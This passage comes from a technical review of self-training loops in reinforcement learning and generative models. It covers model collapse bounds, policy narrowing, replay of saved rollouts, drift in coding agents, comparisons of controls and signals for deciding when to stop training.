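This has the same form as the earlier recursion for errors, with $L = sK$. If $sK$ is below 1, $c_t$ never exceeds $(1-s)/(1-sK)$, which is equivalent to a bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove. If the filter keeps the top tenth and the generated share is 5%, no trajectory becomes more than 1.9 times as common. At a generated share of 10% or more, $sK$ is at least 1 and the bound no longer applies.

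The same limit applies to good behaviour. In that example, a fast gallop that makes up 1% of the original data can never exceed 1.9% of the data, so a policy that copies everything equally will hardly improve. A loop can avoid this by filtering the original data too, as ReST does, but then the original data do less to preserve variety.

Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on images from ten categories, generating 50,000 per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence, which does not directly favor any category, the categories still became increasingly unequal in size. They stayed roughly balanced when original images made up two thirds of the data, and the reward still rose before levelling off. The bound gives no guarantee at those settings, so it is stricter than necessary.

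Original data offer less protection against deliberately bad scoring. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited share of real images could not counteract maliciously chosen ones. Unintentional errors also matter in the long run. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier that accepts or rejects data according to a slightly wrong estimate of the truth. Early rounds improve the model because filtering removes random error. Over many rounds, however, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, and making the verifier stricter changes only how fast this happens.

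In one experiment, a model that started with 500 real images of handwritten digits produced clear digits after 40 rounds with a verifier, which supplied information that the images lacked. Without the verifier, the digits were badly degraded after the same number of rounds.

### Narrowing as a goal

The theory of model collapse applies only partly to policies. Any loss of variety is an error in a generative model, which should reproduce its data, but a policy should earn a high return, and dropping bad actions is part of that aim. A policy still shouldn't lose variety before it has found the best behaviour.

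Suppose an action is a single number, and the return rises until the number reaches 5 and falls beyond it. The policy's actions start normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each round keeps the tenth of actions with the highest returns and fits a new normal distribution to them. The first round moves the mean to 1.76 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.41, so the second round moves the mean only 0.72 further. The mean levels off at about 3, even with unlimited samples and perfectly accurate scores. If the policy kept its original standard deviation, the mean would reach about 5 in three rounds.

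Real policies often narrow to a few of many equally good trajectories, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), cites a test in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned from its own outputs. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. This change helps someone who wants one answer but hurts a training loop that needs rare solutions to hard problems for its next round.

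The same model chose tokens less predictably than a model trained with GRPO, but its solutions were less varied. Token-level randomness is therefore a poor measure of how much the solution methods vary.

Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. Costello and colleagues counted how many of 140 competitive programming problems their smaller model solved at least once in 50 attempts. The number rose from 8 to 13 by the second round, stayed at 13 in the third and fell to 11 in the fourth, a drop too small to show that the model had begun to narrow.

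In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026), the range of starting positions from which a robot succeeded grew in each of three rounds, from 79.7 to 94.5. The paper measures this range as the area enclosed by the outermost successful positions, so it could miss positions inside that area from which the robot begins to fail.

### Replaying an old training run

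Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, tested what happens when a model learns from rollouts it didn't generate. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics with online reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved every rollout. They then trained the base model again from the start, using the same batches in the same order.

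In a replay of the original updates, accuracy rose at first and then fell almost to zero by step 100, though the replay should in principle have reproduced the original run. Importance sampling, a standard correction, adjusts each update for the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. With it, the replay's accuracy tracked the original's until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

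The explanation lies in how the update treats average outcomes. Let $\pi$ be the policy that generated a batch, $\pi^+$ its distribution of correct answers and $\hat\pi$ the replayed policy. Apart from a positive weight, the uncorrected update moves $\hat\pi$ in the direction that increases

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The first term pushes $\hat\pi$ away from the policy that generated the data, while the second pulls it towards the correct answers. The push is zero while the two policies are identical, but small numerical differences soon separate them, and the push then makes the difference larger.

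Maximum-likelihood replay, which imitates all the saved answers, right or wrong, instead reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ and so pulls the model back. With one update per batch and no rewards, it stayed, on average, within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run on each of four benchmarks.

This supports imitation as a way of retraining, but it doesn't show that a self-training loop is safe. The saved batches came from a policy that kept improving on fresh, scored rollouts. They never included the replayed model's own mistakes, which would enter the data in a self-training loop.

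The order of the batches had a large effect. When the model trained on them in reverse order, its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it imitated earlier, weaker policies. Shuffled batches gave a result in between. Training this model repeatedly on the last batch alone brought it within one point of the final policy. A smaller model on school mathematics needed the last 50 batches to come equally close.

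As in the earlier gambling example, old rollouts limit how much a policy can improve if it imitates all the data equally. The regression results do not show this drawback of accumulating data.

### Four causes of drift in software agents

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, studied drift in agents that complete everyday tasks by writing code to operate apps. Only 90 training tasks were available, so a 14-billion-parameter model had to practise each of them many times. Pu and colleagues name four causes of drift:

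- Nothing ties the policy to its starting point, so repeated practice on the same tasks narrows it. They add a small penalty for KL divergence from the base model.
- Several updates reuse the same rollouts, so the later updates learn from a policy that no longer exists. They make one update per batch.
- Averaging over each trajectory first gives less weight to every action in a long one, which favours short attempts over long ones that recover from mistakes. They weight all actions equally.
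- Partial credit rewards progress that may not lead to success. They reward only complete success.

They then retrained the model with one setting changed at a time. The full method completed 79.5% of the test tasks.

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for distance | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
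| Averaging over each trajectory first | −5.4 |
| Partial credit | −1.8 |

Each variant had only one training run, so the effect of partial credit could easily be chance. Using two updates per batch also doubles the total number of updates, which may explain part of that loss. Still, the result fits the replay study, where training on another policy's rollouts was unstable.

The penalty made little difference for the first 70 steps, so a short trial could easily miss its benefit. After step 70, the version without the penalty lost most of its randomness and stopped improving at 81.6% on a set of development tasks, while the version with it reached 87.3%.

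The trained model also solved tasks that the base model rarely solved. It completed 86.9% of tasks in a single run, while the base model solved 58.9% in at least one of four runs. Training did more than make the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, although four runs are too few to find every task the base model could solve.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it mainly limits | What it leaves |
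|---|---|---|
| Keep the original data | Random errors, loss of rare cases | Systematic scoring errors |
| Restart from the first policy | Damage stored in the weights | Flaws stored in the data |
| Penalise distance from the first policy | Size of the change | Errors near the first policy |
| Refresh the scorer | Systematic scoring errors | Habits the policy has already learned |
| Cap the samples per task | Dominance of easy tasks | Loss of variety within a task |

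The permitted distance needs tuning. In a small navigation task with several equally good goals, *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) found that a limit of 0.01 kept all the goals but produced loosely directed movements. A limit of 0.05 improved the movements and still kept several goals, while 0.1 left only one.

A distance penalty can also fail no matter how strong it is. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) used a task with two equally rewarded groups of actions. It tested a method in which a copy of the model sees one of the model's own correct answers and then teaches the model. The slightly more common group supplied more of these answers, became more common still, and eventually replaced the other. GRPO, by contrast, kept both groups with any penalty above zero.

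Capping the number of correct solutions kept per problem reduces the imbalance between easy and hard problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 80% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. From 32 attempts at each, it produces on average about 26 correct solutions to the easy problem and 0.64 to the hard one, a ratio of 40 to 1. A cap of ten, as in ReST-EM, reduces the ratio to about 16 to 1. A cap of one reduces it to about 2 to 1, but discards every alternative solution to the easy problem.

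Some methods encourage variety directly. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) adds a scheduled reward for exploration because imitating past successes alone makes agents too predictable. In *No Model Required* (2026), after six generations, filtering text by the complexity of its word sequences gave 42% more distinct three-word sequences than no filtering. Filtering by the model's own log-probability gave no significant benefit. More varied text isn't necessarily better, so training a policy would still require filtering rollouts by return.

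Refreshing the scorer is the only control in the table that adds new information about what is good. This matters more in later rounds because by then the scorer's judgments largely determine where the model ends up, as Yi and colleagues found. For short loops with a reliable checker, restarting and a cap may be enough, since random drift is small over a few rounds.

### Deciding when to stop

When nearly all rollouts of a task get the same score, filtering has little left to select. This warning sign takes no extra work to measure, and Pu and colleagues saw it as training success passed 99%. At a 99% success rate, only 28% of groups of 32 attempts contain a failure. In their work, the remaining training signal came mostly from the hardest tasks, so adding harder tasks may be more useful than another round on the old ones.

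A falling chance of at least one success in many attempts is a sign of narrowing, even if single-attempt success is still rising. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes using a single round to forecast the chance that coverage of rare cases will later fall below a set level. For generative models, this forecast could serve as a rule for stopping before that coverage is lost. To apply it to a policy, someone would first have to decide which rare behaviours are worth keeping.

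None of these signs shows whether the policy has improved, because that requires estimating its return. For a language model with a checker, researchers can run the policy on problems kept out of training. For a policy that controls a robot or treats a patient, they may want to estimate the return from recorded data alone, but such estimates are least reliable after the policy has changed a lot.

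One method reweights recorded trajectories by how much more likely the new policy is to produce them. The weight of a trajectory is the product of the probability ratios at every step. Suppose the old policy chose evenly between two actions and the new one chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.01, so the average squared weight over $H$ steps is $1.01^H$. A thousand recorded trajectories are then worth about

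$$\frac{1000}{1.01^H}$$

trajectories from the new policy. That is 905 for 10 steps, 370 for 100 steps and 0.05 for the 1,000 steps of a HalfCheetah episode. A small change at each step can therefore make the records useless for this purpose.

A learned value network or dynamics model avoids these products, but its errors also tend to grow as the policy moves away from the data. Offline estimates are therefore most useful for policies that differ only slightly from behaviour well covered by the data.

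Running the policy is more reliable but takes many attempts. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 50% by two standard errors takes about 200 attempts with each policy. Choosing the best of several rounds also biases its measured success rate upward. If five policies all succeed half the time and each gets 200 attempts, the highest measured rate will be about four points too high on average. Measuring the chosen policy again on a fresh set of attempts removes this bias.

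A single decline isn't always a reason to stop, as Recap's box-folding results showed. Saving the policy and data from every round lets a team try one more round and return to an earlier policy if the decline continues.
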